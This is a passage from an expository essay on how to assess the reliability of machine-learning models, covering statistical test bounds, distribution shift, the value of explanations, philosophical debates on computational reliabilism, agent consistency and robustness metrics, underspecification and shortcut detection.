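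$$P\bigl(|\hat A-A|\ge\varepsilon\bigr)\le 2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives $\varepsilon=\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$, which is about 0.043 for 1,000 cases. So in at least 95% of such samples, the measured accuracy is within 4.3 percentage points of the true accuracy. For a model that gets 930 of the 1,000 cases right, the 95% confidence interval is 88.7% to 97.3%.

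The inequality holds regardless of the model's size or whether its reasons are good or absurd. The margin is also conservative because it holds for any true accuracy. For a model that is right about 93% of the time, the usual approximation gives a margin of only 1.6 points. If "acceptable" just means "correct", $A$ is the model's reliability, so the test measures reliability directly, while an explanation could give only indirect evidence of it.

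Grote and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only before anyone draws the sample. A sample may turn out to be unrepresentative, although a large one is unlikely to be.

The guarantee also requires the cases to be independent. If the model tends to be right or wrong about all of a patient's images, a thousand X-rays, ten from each of 100 patients, might give little more precision than 100 independent cases, for which the margin is 13.6 points. The labels must also be correct, because the test measures how often the model agrees with them.

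Developers often break another condition, which is that nobody may use the test cases to choose the model. Grote and colleagues conclude that a developer can use a test set only once. If a developer tests $k$ finished models on the same cases and keeps the best, a margin that covers all of them at once replaces $\ln 40$ with $\ln(40k)$:

| Test cases | Margin for one model | Margin for the best of 100 models |
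|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.6 points | 20.4 points |
| 1,000 | 4.3 points | 6.4 points |
| 10,000 | 1.4 points | 2.0 points |

Choosing the best score also biases it upward. If 100 programs guessed at random between two equally likely answers on 1,000 cases, the best of them would typically score about 54%. The bias gets worse if the developer adjusts a model after each look at its score, because the later models then depend on the test cases and the simple correction no longer applies. Scorzato (2024), in *Reliability and Interpretability in Science and Deep Learning*, describes a subtler form of reuse. A researcher who has read an article that used certain data should not, strictly speaking, test her design on those data, because the article may have influenced the design. This is hard to avoid in a field where most research relies on a few popular data sets.

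Distribution shift breaks the guarantee in a different way, because the test sample then comes from conditions that differ from those in use. Suppose a model has accuracy $a$ on the kinds of case in the test, and a share $q$ of the cases in use are of other kinds. If its accuracy on the tested kinds stays the same, its overall accuracy in use could be anywhere from $(1-q)a$ to $(1-q)a+q$. When $a$ is 93% and $q$ is 10%, the range is 83.7% to 93.7%. Testing more cases of the same kinds would not narrow this range.

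Testing can miss rare failures even without a shift. If a condition arises once in 1,000 cases, a random test of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of not including it. A model that always failed under that condition would lose only 0.1 percentage points of accuracy, but the failure might matter a great deal to the person affected. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below $p$ takes about $3/p$ trials without a failure. Aviation sometimes requires a rate below one failure per billion hours, which would take about three billion hours of failure-free testing to show.

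Duede (2022), in *Instruments, agents, and artificial intelligence*, adds that there may be so many kinds of unusual event that unusual events as a group are fairly common. A test set can include many unusual events and still miss most kinds. He also cites evidence of "underspecification", where training can produce many models that score equally well on tests but behave very differently in use. The test scores then give no reason to prefer one of these models over another.

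### What an explanation adds

Knowing which features the models depend on might help someone choose between them. The reasoning goes as follows:

1. The model depends on feature $F$.
2. The link between $F$ and the right answer will hold in use, or it will not.
3. Therefore the model's performance will carry over to use, or it will not.

An attribution method provided the first premise by showing that the discussion-group classifier relied on the word "Posting". The premise that this link would fail elsewhere came from a person who knew that message headers have nothing to do with religion and vary between collections. She could not have learned this by studying the model's weights.

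The same explanation can therefore support opposite conclusions in different settings. An X-ray classifier might rely partly on the word "PORTABLE" printed in the corner of an image. In a hospital that uses its portable scanner only for patients who are too ill to move, the word is a real sign of illness as long as that policy lasts. If the hospital starts to use the scanner for routine checks, the link will weaken and the classifier will probably raise too many false alarms. The model and its explanation are identical in both situations, so only someone who knows how the hospital uses its scanners can tell which one applies.

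An explanation can sometimes warn of a failure before anyone has data from the new conditions, which a test on familiar cases can't do. It is also more informative than a single wrong answer, which may be due to chance. If an explanation lists a word printed in the image as the top reason for a prediction, the model's predictions for all images with that word are in doubt. But the explanation doesn't show how much accuracy the model will lose, because that depends on how many predictions depend on the word.

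Explanations can justify doubt about a model more easily than confidence in it. One unstable feature is enough for doubt, but confidence that performance will carry over requires knowing that the links to all the features that matter will hold. Finding no unstable feature doesn't establish this, because a reviewer who reads a sample of explanations can miss rare problems, just as a test can. If a printed mark decides 2% of a classifier's predictions, a reviewer who reads the explanations of 50 random predictions has a 36% chance of seeing no case of it. She would need to read about 150 to reduce that chance to 5%.

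She may also see the feature and not recognise it. Grote's *The Allure of Simplicity* (2023) discusses deep learning models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays by relying on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. These are easy to recognise as bad reasons. But when a heat map highlights part of a lung, it shows a doctor where to look but not what the model found there, which might be disease or a texture that one scanner produces. Many diseases also have no known biomarkers, so a strange feature might be an accident of the data or a real sign that doctors have not yet noticed.

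Grote describes a more thorough check of a model that predicts acute kidney injury up to 48 hours ahead. The developers set individual variables to zero to see how the predictions changed, and tested whether the model could also predict known markers of the condition. He considers these tests useful, but thinks they don't guarantee stable performance because the model uses so many variables. In his view, transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise well. Larger and more varied training data might be enough, although medical data sets tend to be small.

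### The case for relying on outside checks

Since explanations have these limits, some philosophers argue that people can do without them. The most developed version of this view is computational reliabilism, which Durán and Formanek (2018) proposed for computer simulations in *Grounds for trust*. A simulation carries out far more steps than anyone could check, but they use process reliabilism to argue that a researcher can still be justified in believing its results if the simulation is reliable. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a reliable espresso machine and an unreliable one each make a good cup today, the unreliable one by luck. The reliable machine's next cup is more likely to be good.

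Ordinary process reliabilism requires only that the process be reliable, whether or not anyone knows that it is. Durán and Formanek also require the researcher to have reasons for thinking so, and they list four sources of such reasons:

- Verification and validation: checking that the program solves its equations correctly, and that its results match measurements of the real world.
- Robustness analysis: checking whether models with different structures produce the same result. Their example compares two simulations of an epidemic in Italy, one of which represents individual people and the other whole populations. (This is agreement between models, and not robustness in the sense of a small loss when conditions change.)
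- A history of successful and unsuccessful uses.
- Expert knowledge, which they regard as rather weak by itself.

Each source must also be reliable. For instance, a simulation that starts from random numbers is no more reliable than the program that generates them. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

Grote and colleagues describe a related position in Krishnan's *Against Interpretability* (2020), which holds that people can justify using a model without access to its workings. Krishnan makes exceptions for public trust, since people often believe they need to know a model's logic to trust it, and for scientific discovery, where the workings may suggest hypotheses. Grote and colleagues reply that discovery is hardly an exception where reliability is concerned, because a hypothesis has to pass further scientific tests and it does not matter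 whether the model really contained it.

London (2019), whose argument Grote summarises, compares models to drugs. Doctors prescribe many drugs without knowing how they work, because randomised trials have shown that the drugs are effective. London would hold models to the same standard, and warns that causal explanations often mislead when causal knowledge is incomplete. Grote objects that drug trial results often hold outside the trial if the participants were representative, whereas a model's performance can fall sharply at another hospital in the same city. A defender of London could answer that each hospital should run its own test. That seems a good answer where a hospital can afford the test, but the test still covers only present conditions.

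### Whether opacity undermines those checks

Duede accepts that scientists can be justified in relying on deep learning models, but he denies that any of the familiar grounds for reliance explains why. He thinks a good track record is not enough, because of rare events and underspecification. He then considers whether scientists could rely on a model as they rely on an instrument or an expert.

Galileo kept improving his telescopes when nobody could properly explain refraction, and people measured temperature with mercury long before they had a theory of it. This history seems to support the reliabilists, but Duede replies that these instruments work through physical processes that behave the same way every time within established limits. A deep learning model has no such physical connection to what it describes, because its output depends only on a learned function.

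The more important difference between a thermometer and a model is probably the number of conditions to test. A finished model also computes the same function every time, so careful testing might establish its limits if there were only a few conditions. Someone calibrating a thermometer has to vary the temperature and perhaps a few other things. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of about 150,000 numbers, and nobody knows in advance which combinations of them will matter.

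Duede's comparison with simulations is more damaging to computational reliabilism. Nobody can check every step of a simulation, but its equations come from accepted theory, and mathematicians know when the methods for solving them work. A classifier has no such equations. Verification can show that its software runs as the programmers intended, but they did not give it a theory of pneumonia to follow. Grote and colleagues note that the lack of a theory of deep learning makes formal guarantees difficult. They also suspect that computational reliabilism assumes part of what it should provide. Expert knowledge and a history of use are good evidence in a field with settled standards, but models can unsettle those standards, as in the dispute over how much weight judges should give to algorithmic risk estimates.

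The comparison with experts fails for a similar reason. A physicist may believe a theorem on a respected mathematician's word, but only because somebody has checked the proof. Nobody can check a model's reasons in that way, even if it has any. Duede does not think attribution methods supply those reasons, because they estimate how the output would change if the input were slightly different. People don't usually learn an expert's reasons by estimating how she would answer a different question. He still considers interpretability research a promising source of a new kind of justification.

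In a later manuscript, *Machine learning, justification, and computational reliabilism*, Durán extends the theory to machine learning and makes clear that it requires more than a high score. His example is a neural network that Wu and Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They used about 1,850 identity photographs, including 730 of people who had convictions or were wanted by the police, and reported an accuracy of about 95%. When they retrained the network on random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which they took as evidence against overfitting. Durán argues that they still had no justification for believing that anyone was a criminal because of their face. For him, reliability also depends on the scientific practice around a model and on debate in the communities that use it.

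Durán presents this as a case where transparency would not help, since knowing which facial measurements the network used would not justify its verdicts. But the objection to the network has the same form as the reasoning from features. The network depends on facial traits, and background knowledge gives no reason to expect a stable link between those traits and crime. Durán acknowledges in a footnote that a supporter of explanation tools could argue this. Nobody needed such a tool here because the developers had said that the input was a face. If the input had been a whole medical record, someone would first have had to find out which parts the model used. Reliabilists and supporters of explanation both depend on domain knowledge, and an explanation can show where to apply it.

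### Whether reliability can be assessed without a simple model

Scorzato makes a stronger claim than Duede, that interpretability is a precondition for any plausible assessment of reliability. He starts from the fact that infinitely many models fit any finite set of data but make different predictions about the next case, so any estimate of error rests on assumptions that the data cannot establish. To assess a prediction, a scientist has to choose a class of rival models and calculate how uncertain the prediction is, given those rivals. In established sciences, scientists roughly agree on which rivals to take seriously. But a deep network has so many variations of similar complexity that nobody can say which belong in the class, so the error estimates become wider and less certain.

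Scorzato uses "interpretability" to mean the simplicity of all the assumptions needed to reproduce a model's outputs. A model can be interpretable in this sense even if nobody can follow its calculations. Physicists can't follow the millions of operations in a large simulation, but a few equations determine the result. For a deep network, the assumptions may have to include the training data and the initial weights, because nobody knows which details matter. A heat map would not simplify these assumptions. His argument therefore supports using simpler models more than explaining complex ones. Logistic regression, for instance, uses a fixed list of features, so its users can identify cases outside its range and withhold predictions for them.

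The best reply is that Hoeffding's inequality does not need a class of rival models. Suppose a library has used a program to transcribe a million scanned pages. By checking 1,000 random pages by hand, it can estimate the share of correctly transcribed pages in the whole archive to within 4.3 percentage points. The library doesn't need to assume anything about the program, and since the archive is already complete, it doesn't need to assume anything about the future either.

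Scorzato would answer that most models must handle future cases, which nobody can sample, so we have to assume that the future will be like the past. That is true, but simple models need the same assumption. A lender's rule about incomes above £40,000 will admit different people as wages rise, however easy it is to read. A simple rule does make it easier to see which changes would matter, so his argument is more convincing for reliability under changing conditions than for reliability in general. He also makes a weaker version of the claim, that less interpretability makes an assessment less plausible.

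Scorzato agrees with the reliabilists about models whose outputs someone can check independently. If a model suggests drugs and a laboratory tests each one, the laboratory tests ensure reliability and the model only saves time. Checking the outputs is not enough when users also need to know what the model missed, as in a search for breaches of regulations. Nor is it possible when there is no time, as in a safety system that has to react immediately.

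### Choosing between testing and inspection

The stakes determine how accurate a model has to be, and therefore how large a test has to be. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) criticise computational reliabilism for not setting a threshold for reliability. They argue that being right more often than wrong is only a minimum, and that the threshold should depend on the moral stakes of each use and distinguish false alarms from missed cases. They also argue that reliability depends on the user. If a rescue robot's screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain there is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. They think the best evidence of reliability for most users is certification by people able to assess the system.

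Testing alone is reasonable when a practitioner can draw a fresh random sample from the actual conditions of use, expects those conditions to stay the same, and can tolerate an error rate that the sample is large enough to measure. The library is in this position. A hospital that uses one scanner on a stable group of patients is close to this position if it repeats the test periodically. An independent check on every output strengthens the case for testing alone.

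Inspecting a model is more valuable when it is about to move to conditions from which nobody has labelled cases, when the test data come from the same collection as the training data, or when several models score similarly and there is no other way to choose between them. Inspection requires someone who knows the domain well enough to judge whether a feature will keep its meaning. Without that person, the money is probably better spent on labelling cases from the new conditions.

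Even a small test is often more useful than a long inspection. If the hospital wants to use its classifier at a second site, 200 labelled images drawn at random there would let it estimate accuracy to within 9.6 points, which is enough to reveal a collapse but not a modest decline. If it has no such images, it should check what the classifier depends on. Dependence on a printed scanner mark would be a good reason to delay. Finding nothing suspicious would be a much weaker reason to go ahead, and the hospital should still label images from the new site as soon as it can. Where a single rare failure could kill someone, a few hundred test cases or explanations would not be enough to rule it out, so the hospital would also need to limit what the classifier may decide by itself.

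## Measuring whether predictions are consistent and stable

A test on randomly drawn cases estimates how often a system is right, but it usually runs each case only once, on one version of the model. A hospital may also want to know whether its classifier would give the same patient the same answer tomorrow, with a slightly brighter image, or after retraining. It can check by running the same case again, changing the input in ways that should not matter, and comparing several trained versions of the model. Because these measurements compare outputs with one another, they often need no correct labels, but they also cannot establish that any of the outputs are right.

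### Running the same case again

A system built on a language model often gives different answers to the same input, whereas a trained image classifier normally gives the same output every time it runs on the same image. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Answers can vary even at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most probable word. Computers round the results of additions, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order may depend on how many other requests the server is handling. If two words are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may then differ.

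This probably matters most for agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, because each action affects what the agent has to deal with next. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* measures the effect with a score called outcome consistency. If an agent attempts each of $T$ tasks several times, and $\hat p_t$ is the share of its attempts at task $t$ that succeed, the score is

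$$C=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2$$

An agent that succeeds in four out of five runs of a task scores $(2\times0.8-1)^2=0.36$ for outcome consistency on that task. An agent that fails all five runs scores $(2\times0-1)^2=1$, the highest possible value. Outcome consistency therefore doesn't measure correctness, since an agent that never completed any task would have a perfect score.

An agent that usually succeeds can score only 0.36 because the score measures agreement between runs. If an agent succeeds with probability 0.8, two separate runs have the same outcome with probability $0.8^2+0.2^2=0.68$. The formula rescales this so that 0.5, the agreement expected from coin tosses, becomes 0 and perfect agreement remains 1, so 0.68 becomes 0.36.

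The score can distinguish between agents with equal accuracy. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of their runs. One always completes the same 60% of tasks and always fails the rest, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so its long-run score is 0.04. A company could give the first agent only the tasks it can do, but no such set of tasks exists for the second.

Five runs give only a rough measurement. A task can score only 1, 0.36 or 0.04, and the average score is biased upward by $4p(1-p)/K$, where $K$ is the number of runs and $p$ is the true chance of success. With five runs, an agent that succeeds half the time at random would score 0.2 on average when it should score 0. Running each task more times reduces this bias, but adding tasks does not.

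### How consistent agents are

Researchers at Princeton University, who devised the score, used it to test agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They gave the agents tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA's questions require an agent to search the web, read files or run calculations, and the researchers used 165 of them. In τ-bench, an agent deals with simulated airline customers and changes their bookings in a database, and it succeeds if the database ends in the correct state. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the Princeton team used only the other 26.

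They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where that setting was available. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did not have it, so some of their variation may come from random word choice.

Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and agents often failed tasks they had completed in another run. This is easy to miss when a task counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. An agent with an 80% chance of completing a task has a more than 99.9% chance of completing it at least once in five runs, but only a 33% chance of completing it in all five.

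Agents tended to use the same types of action from run to run, but in a different order. Their use of computing resources also varied, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can find more ways to attempt a task. Some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions than on easier ones, probably because they failed the hardest ones every time.

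The study also combines consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of model releases, this score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. The agents' repeatability, stability and predictability therefore improved more slowly than their accuracy. The score does not measure the probability of an acceptable output, because the researchers designed it to be independent of accuracy. An agent whose success rate rises from 40% to 70% under its conditions of use has become much more reliable in the ordinary engineering sense, even if its behaviour is no more repeatable. An earlier preprint of the study described the consistency calculation incorrectly, so scores quoted from it may not match the published ones.

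### Changing the input in ways that should not matter

For a single input $x$, one can make random alterations $x'$ and measure how often the prediction stays the same:

$$S(x)=P\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\bigr)$$

Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, calls this quantity probabilistic robustness. If 997 of 1,000 slightly altered copies of an X-ray keep the original prediction, the estimate is 0.997. A worst-case test would instead fail the model because of the other three copies. That is the right standard against an attacker, who will search for exactly such copies, but Zhao argues that the proportion is more useful where nobody is trying to cause a mistake. (Ruling out every exception requires a proof, since sampling can always miss one.)

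The measured consistency of predictions depends on which changes to the input one allows and how often each occurs, so someone who knows the task has to decide both. Mirroring a chest X-ray from left to right should not affect whether a classifier reports pneumonia, but it should affect which lung the classifier names.

Some papers average $S(x)$ over all the inputs a model will receive and call the result "reliability". This is misleading because the average counts unchanged predictions whether or not they are correct. The program that answers "no pneumonia" for every image would score 1.

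The Princeton researchers measured robustness differently, by dividing an agent's accuracy under changed conditions by its original accuracy, with a maximum of 1:

$$R=\min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{changed}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\,1\right)$$

The agents were tested under three kinds of change. A language model wrote five new versions of each instruction in the style of a hurried user, with abbreviations and typos. A program changed the format of data and tools, so that "14:00:00" might become "2:00 PM". Another program injected faults such as timeouts and server errors into 20% of the agents' tool calls.

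Most agents lost little accuracy from the faults or the new formats, but the effect of rewording varied widely between models. Most leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several lost a lot of accuracy on GAIA. The researchers suggest this is because τ-bench's airline tasks allow only a few sensible sequences of actions, whereas an agent that reads a GAIA question slightly differently may begin a different search.

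They find it surprising that agents handle technical failures better than a change of wording. But the fault test may have been much easier than the 20% fault rate implies. In their published pseudocode, the program that injects a fault also retries the call up to three times before the agent receives an error, with success probabilities of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 10.5% of the time, so an error reaches the agent in about 2.1% of calls. An agent that makes ten calls would have only a 19% chance of receiving any error. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the high scores are weak evidence that agents can recover from faults.

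The ratio can also hide changes that cancel out. Suppose an agent completes 60 of 100 tasks, and rewording makes it fail 15 of these but complete 15 others. The ratio is still 1, although the outcome changed on 30 tasks. Comparing outcomes task by task would reveal these changes.

The study's other two dimensions improved more clearly. Recent models were better calibrated, although their confidence was no better at predicting which GAIA tasks they would fail. They also broke fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation in the airline tasks.

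### Whether stability follows from mastering a task

The Princeton researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would also be perfectly consistent, but they think current agents are too far from perfect accuracy for this to matter. Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that the link between accuracy and consistency appears well before accuracy is perfect. They think robustness to rewording comes mainly from mastering a task, so researchers may be able to spend less effort measuring it separately.

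They tested nine open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on 100 examples from each of six data sets. These ranged from judging whether film reviews are positive to answering graduate-level science questions. Each example had 24 versions, which combined two wordings, two numbers of worked examples, three levels of random clutter in the text and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on an example only if it gave the same answer to all 24 versions. For model $m$, the score is

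$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[m(x_i^{1})=m(x_i^{2})=\dots=m(x_i^{24})\bigr]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if all the answers match and 0 otherwise.

Across all pairs of models and data sets, average performance explained 92.4% of the variation in robustness. On the film reviews, the models were right 95% to 97% of the time and gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81% to 94% of the reviews. If mistakes were independent, even a model that was right 97% of the time would get all 24 versions right for only 48% of the reviews.

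These results are good evidence that models are more stable on easier tasks. They are less useful for choosing between two models on the same task, because models with similar accuracy can differ in robustness. On a set of yes-or-no reading questions, two versions of OpenAI's gpt-oss model were both right about 94% of the time, but the larger was robust on 78% of the questions and the smaller on 56%. The smaller model's few errors were therefore spread over almost half of the questions, and which ones it got wrong depended on the wording.

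A model can also have low accuracy and high robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues include results from a separate collection of tasks about tables, which measures robustness by how much a model's score varies between versions of a question. On one set of financial questions, the least accurate of 14 models was right only 4% of the time but had the highest robustness, 0.63. Like the agent that always fails, it had a high robustness score because it failed so consistently.

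The two studies seem to disagree most directly about difficulty, since the Princeton researchers found no systematic relation between robustness and the difficulty of GAIA questions. Part of the disagreement may come from how each study measured robustness. If rewording reduces accuracy from 90% to 81% on easy questions and from 30% to 27% on hard ones, the Princeton ratio is 0.9 in both cases. Strict agreement could still be much lower on the hard questions, because an agent might give a different wrong answer each time.

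The tasks are also different. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues did not test agents that use tools, and they warn against extending their results to such agents. Small instabilities can build up over many steps. If each of 30 steps gives the same result 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence is the same only 74% of the time.

Researchers could try to reconcile the findings by measuring strict agreement on agent tasks of widely varying difficulty, including some that agents almost always complete. If agents were stable on these easy tasks, the Princeton results would mostly reflect tasks that agents have not yet mastered. If rewording the easy tasks still changed the outcome, mastery of single questions would not reliably predict stability in longer work. Until someone runs this test, it seems sensible to expect more stability on easy tasks but still measure it, especially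 for agents.

### Retraining the model

Rerunning a model and altering its inputs both leave its weights alone. Developers retrain models regularly, however, and training involves arbitrary choices. One is the random seed, a number that determines the initial weights and the order in which the model sees its training examples. To measure how much such choices matter, a developer can train $M$ versions $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and calculate how often a pair of them agree on the same $n$ cases:

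$$A=\frac{2}{M(M-1)}\sum_{j<k}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\bigl[f_j(x_i)=f_k(x_i)\bigr]$$

Two models with the same accuracy can make different predictions. If each is right on 95% of the test cases and they never make a mistake on the same case, they disagree on 10% of the cases. They may disagree much more when conditions change.

This is the underspecification that Duede warned of. The best-known account of it is *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020), which compares it to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. Such a system has many equally good solutions. If we know only that two numbers add up to 10, they could equally be 3 and 7 or 4 and 6.

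D'Amour and colleagues varied details that hardly affected test accuracy, such as the random seed, in systems for recognising images, processing language, reading medical images and predicting outcomes from health records. They then ran "stress tests" on the resulting models. These tests compared accuracy between groups of cases, measured accuracy on data that differed from the training data in a specific way, or altered single inputs to check whether the output changed as it should. In every application, models with nearly the same test accuracy behaved differently on some stress tests.

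This variation between models helps distinguish underspecification from another cause of failure. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin lesion classifier that relied on ink marks surgeons had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink predicted the answer in the training data and may have carried information not visible in the skin, so any model trained for the best accuracy on those data would probably use it, including one retrained with a new seed. In an underspecified problem, some equally accurate models use sound features and others do not, and which kind the developer gets is a matter of chance. Disagreement between retrained models is therefore a warning, but agreement does not show that the models use sound features.

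Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, develops the same concern for models whose outputs people treat as measurements. Suppose that several models are legitimate ways of measuring the same quantity, such as temperature. Her condition, measurement stability, requires any two of them, $m_1$ and $m_2$, to give about the same value for every observation $o$ in every context $c$ where the quantity keeps its meaning:

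$$m_1(o,c)\approx m_2(o,c)$$

No test of a single model can establish measurement stability, because that requires measuring the same quantity across different models. Robustness can be tested on one model by changing its input.

Žliobaitė illustrates the difference with readings from an air-quality monitor. She trained two linear models to infer temperature from overlapping sets of chemical sensors and tested them on later data. The models had similar errors, calibration and sensitivity to random noise in the inputs. But the difference between their outputs varied systematically with the true temperature, which would not happen if they differed only by random error.

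She concludes that we cannot tell from such a disagreement which model is wrong, and that the measurement is not well defined. This is convincing for a quantity such as "disease severity", which may have no independent standard, but less so for temperature, since one can check both models against a thermometer. She chose the two sets of sensors to demonstrate the problem, so the experiment shows that it can occur, but not how common it is. In either case, she gives developers sound practical advice to train several versions, measure how far they disagree, and consider accepting slightly lower accuracy for more agreement.

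### Comparing explanations of equally accurate models

Retrained models can agree on every available case and still depend on different features. Suppose that every pneumonia patient in a hospital's data has a cloudy patch in the lung, and that the ward for confirmed cases prints its own label on their images. No healthy patient has either. Let $a$ be 1 if the patch is present and $b$ be 1 if the label is, and otherwise 0. A model computes

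$$w\,a+(1-w)\,b$$

and reports pneumonia if the result is above 0.5. Since $a$ and $b$ are always equal in these data, every value of $w$ from 0 to 1 gives perfect accuracy. Training might produce one model with $w=0.8$ and another with $w=0.3$, and they would agree on every held-out image.

At a second hospital that prints no such labels, $b$ is always 0, so the result for an ill patient is $w$. The model with $w=0.8$ finds every case, while the model with $w=0.3$ misses them all. Someone who compared the weights could have predicted this difference without any images from the second hospital.

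Few models are this easy to read, but the same comparison is possible with feature attribution:

1. Train several versions with different seeds, and keep those with about the same held-out accuracy.
2. Compute attributions for the same set of cases under every version.
3. Look for features that matter a lot in some versions and very little in others.
4. Ask someone who knows the domain which of these features will keep their meaning in use.
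5. Test the versions on cases where the features come apart, such as images with the label covered.

The last step matters because attributions can differ for other reasons. LIME, for example, uses random samples, so its scores vary between runs on the same model. An attribution method may also divide credit somewhat arbitrarily between two features that almost always occur together. It is therefore worth checking how much a single model's explanations vary before comparing different models.

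The comparison can also help in choosing a model. D'Amour and colleagues found that favouring models with sound reasons need not reduce test accuracy, which makes sense if many equally accurate models are available. But if all the versions depend on the same feature, comparing them will not show whether that feature is bad.

### Turning robustness into an estimate of reliability

As with the two X-ray classifiers, we can estimate reliability by averaging the error rates under different conditions, weighted by how often each condition occurs. For example, a depot might use a camera to read the addresses on parcels. Some labels are flat and clean, some are creased, and a few are wet or torn.

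| Condition of label | Share of parcels | Error rate | Contribution to total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat and clean | 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.07% |
| Creased | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.25% |
| Wet or torn | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.00% |
| All parcels | 1.00 | | 1.32% |

The camera misreads 1.32% of parcels, and about three quarters of its errors come from wet or torn labels, the rarest kind. Halving the error rate on those labels would reduce the overall rate to 0.82%. Eliminating every error on clean labels, which most parcels have, would reduce it only to 1.25%. If the developer tested equal numbers of each kind and forgot to weight the results by how common each kind is, the estimate would be about 7%, more than five times the true rate.

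Testing each kind separately is still worthwhile if the depot knows what share of its parcels each kind makes up. With 200 tests of each kind, the standard error of the weighted total is about 0.27 percentage points, compared with 0.47 points for 600 parcels drawn at random. The shares need to be accurate, so the depot should update them if its mix of parcels changes.

In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) turn this calculation into a general method for classifiers. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and again calculate the total error as a weighted sum, $\sum_i q_i\lambda_i$, where $q_i$ is the probability that an input the model receives in use falls into cell $i$ and $\lambda_i$ is the model's error rate there.

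To estimate $\lambda_i$, they sample random inputs from the cell and count how many the model misclassifies. This is very similar to Zhao's measure of robustness, except that it compares each prediction with the correct answer for the cell instead of the model's original prediction, so predictions that are stable but wrong count as errors. They estimate $q_i$ from usage data and carry the uncertainty in both quantities through to the total.

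Each cell must be small enough that every point in it has the same correct answer. In a simple example with two kinds of points in a square, the closest points of different kinds were 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues used cells 0.004 wide. This gave 62,500 cells, even though each input had only two numbers. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of values in an input, so for images they first compress each picture into a short list of features.

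The method also assumes that the model is better than chance in cells without any labelled data, because Dong and colleagues take its most common prediction there as the correct answer. If the model is consistently wrong in such a cell, the method will record almost no errors. They also assume at first that the available data reflect how often each kind of input occurs in use, but acknowledge that this is often false because developers tend to balance their training data between categories. In that case, the depot would need to count labels on a normal working day.

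*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* argues that nobody can yet supply such frequencies for agents, because an agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. This seems right for a general assistant. But an airline that uses an agent only for bookings and refunds has records of how often customers make each kind of request. It could measure the agent's failure rate on each kind, including reworded and repeated requests, and weight the results as the depot does.

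## Finding features a model should not depend on

Comparing retrained versions of a model cannot expose a bad feature that all the versions rely on, such as the surgeons' ink marks in the skin lesion images. Finding such a feature requires examining what a model depends on, deciding whether it looks suspicious, and testing the suspicion.

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in all the conditions where the model is used. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. According to the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was responding to his questioners' facial expressions and could not answer when he couldn't see their faces. Hiding the suspected cue is still the best way to confirm that a model relies on a shortcut.

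### The procedure

The search has six steps:

1. Explain many of the model's predictions, including correct ones.
2. Group the explanations, so that a person can look at a few kinds instead of thousands of cases.
3. State a suspected shortcut as a claim about how the output will change.
4. Edit the feature in real inputs by adding, removing or swapping it.
5. Measure the change in the output, and compare it with the effect of similar edits elsewhere in the input.
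6. Test the model on data where the shortcut is absent.

The first step can miss any feature that the chosen kind of explanation cannot express. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". LIME explains an image's label by hiding patches of the image, but every patch has the sepia tone, so no list of patches would reveal the reason for the label.

Reviewers also have limited time, so it matters which explanations they see. For this, Ribeiro and colleagues propose a method called submodular pick. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of the weight that feature $j$ has in the explanation of case $i$, and let $I_j=\sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$ be the feature's overall importance. The method looks for a small set $V$ of cases that covers as much importance as possible:

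$$c(V)=\sum_j \mathbf{1}\bigl[W_{ij}>0\text{ for some } i\in V\bigr]\,I_j$$

A program builds the set one case at a time, always adding the case that increases coverage most. This achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage and avoids showing a reviewer the same reason repeatedly. But a shortcut that affects few predictions has low importance, so the method may leave it out. Grouping has a similar weakness, because a rare shortcut forms a small group that is easy to overlook.

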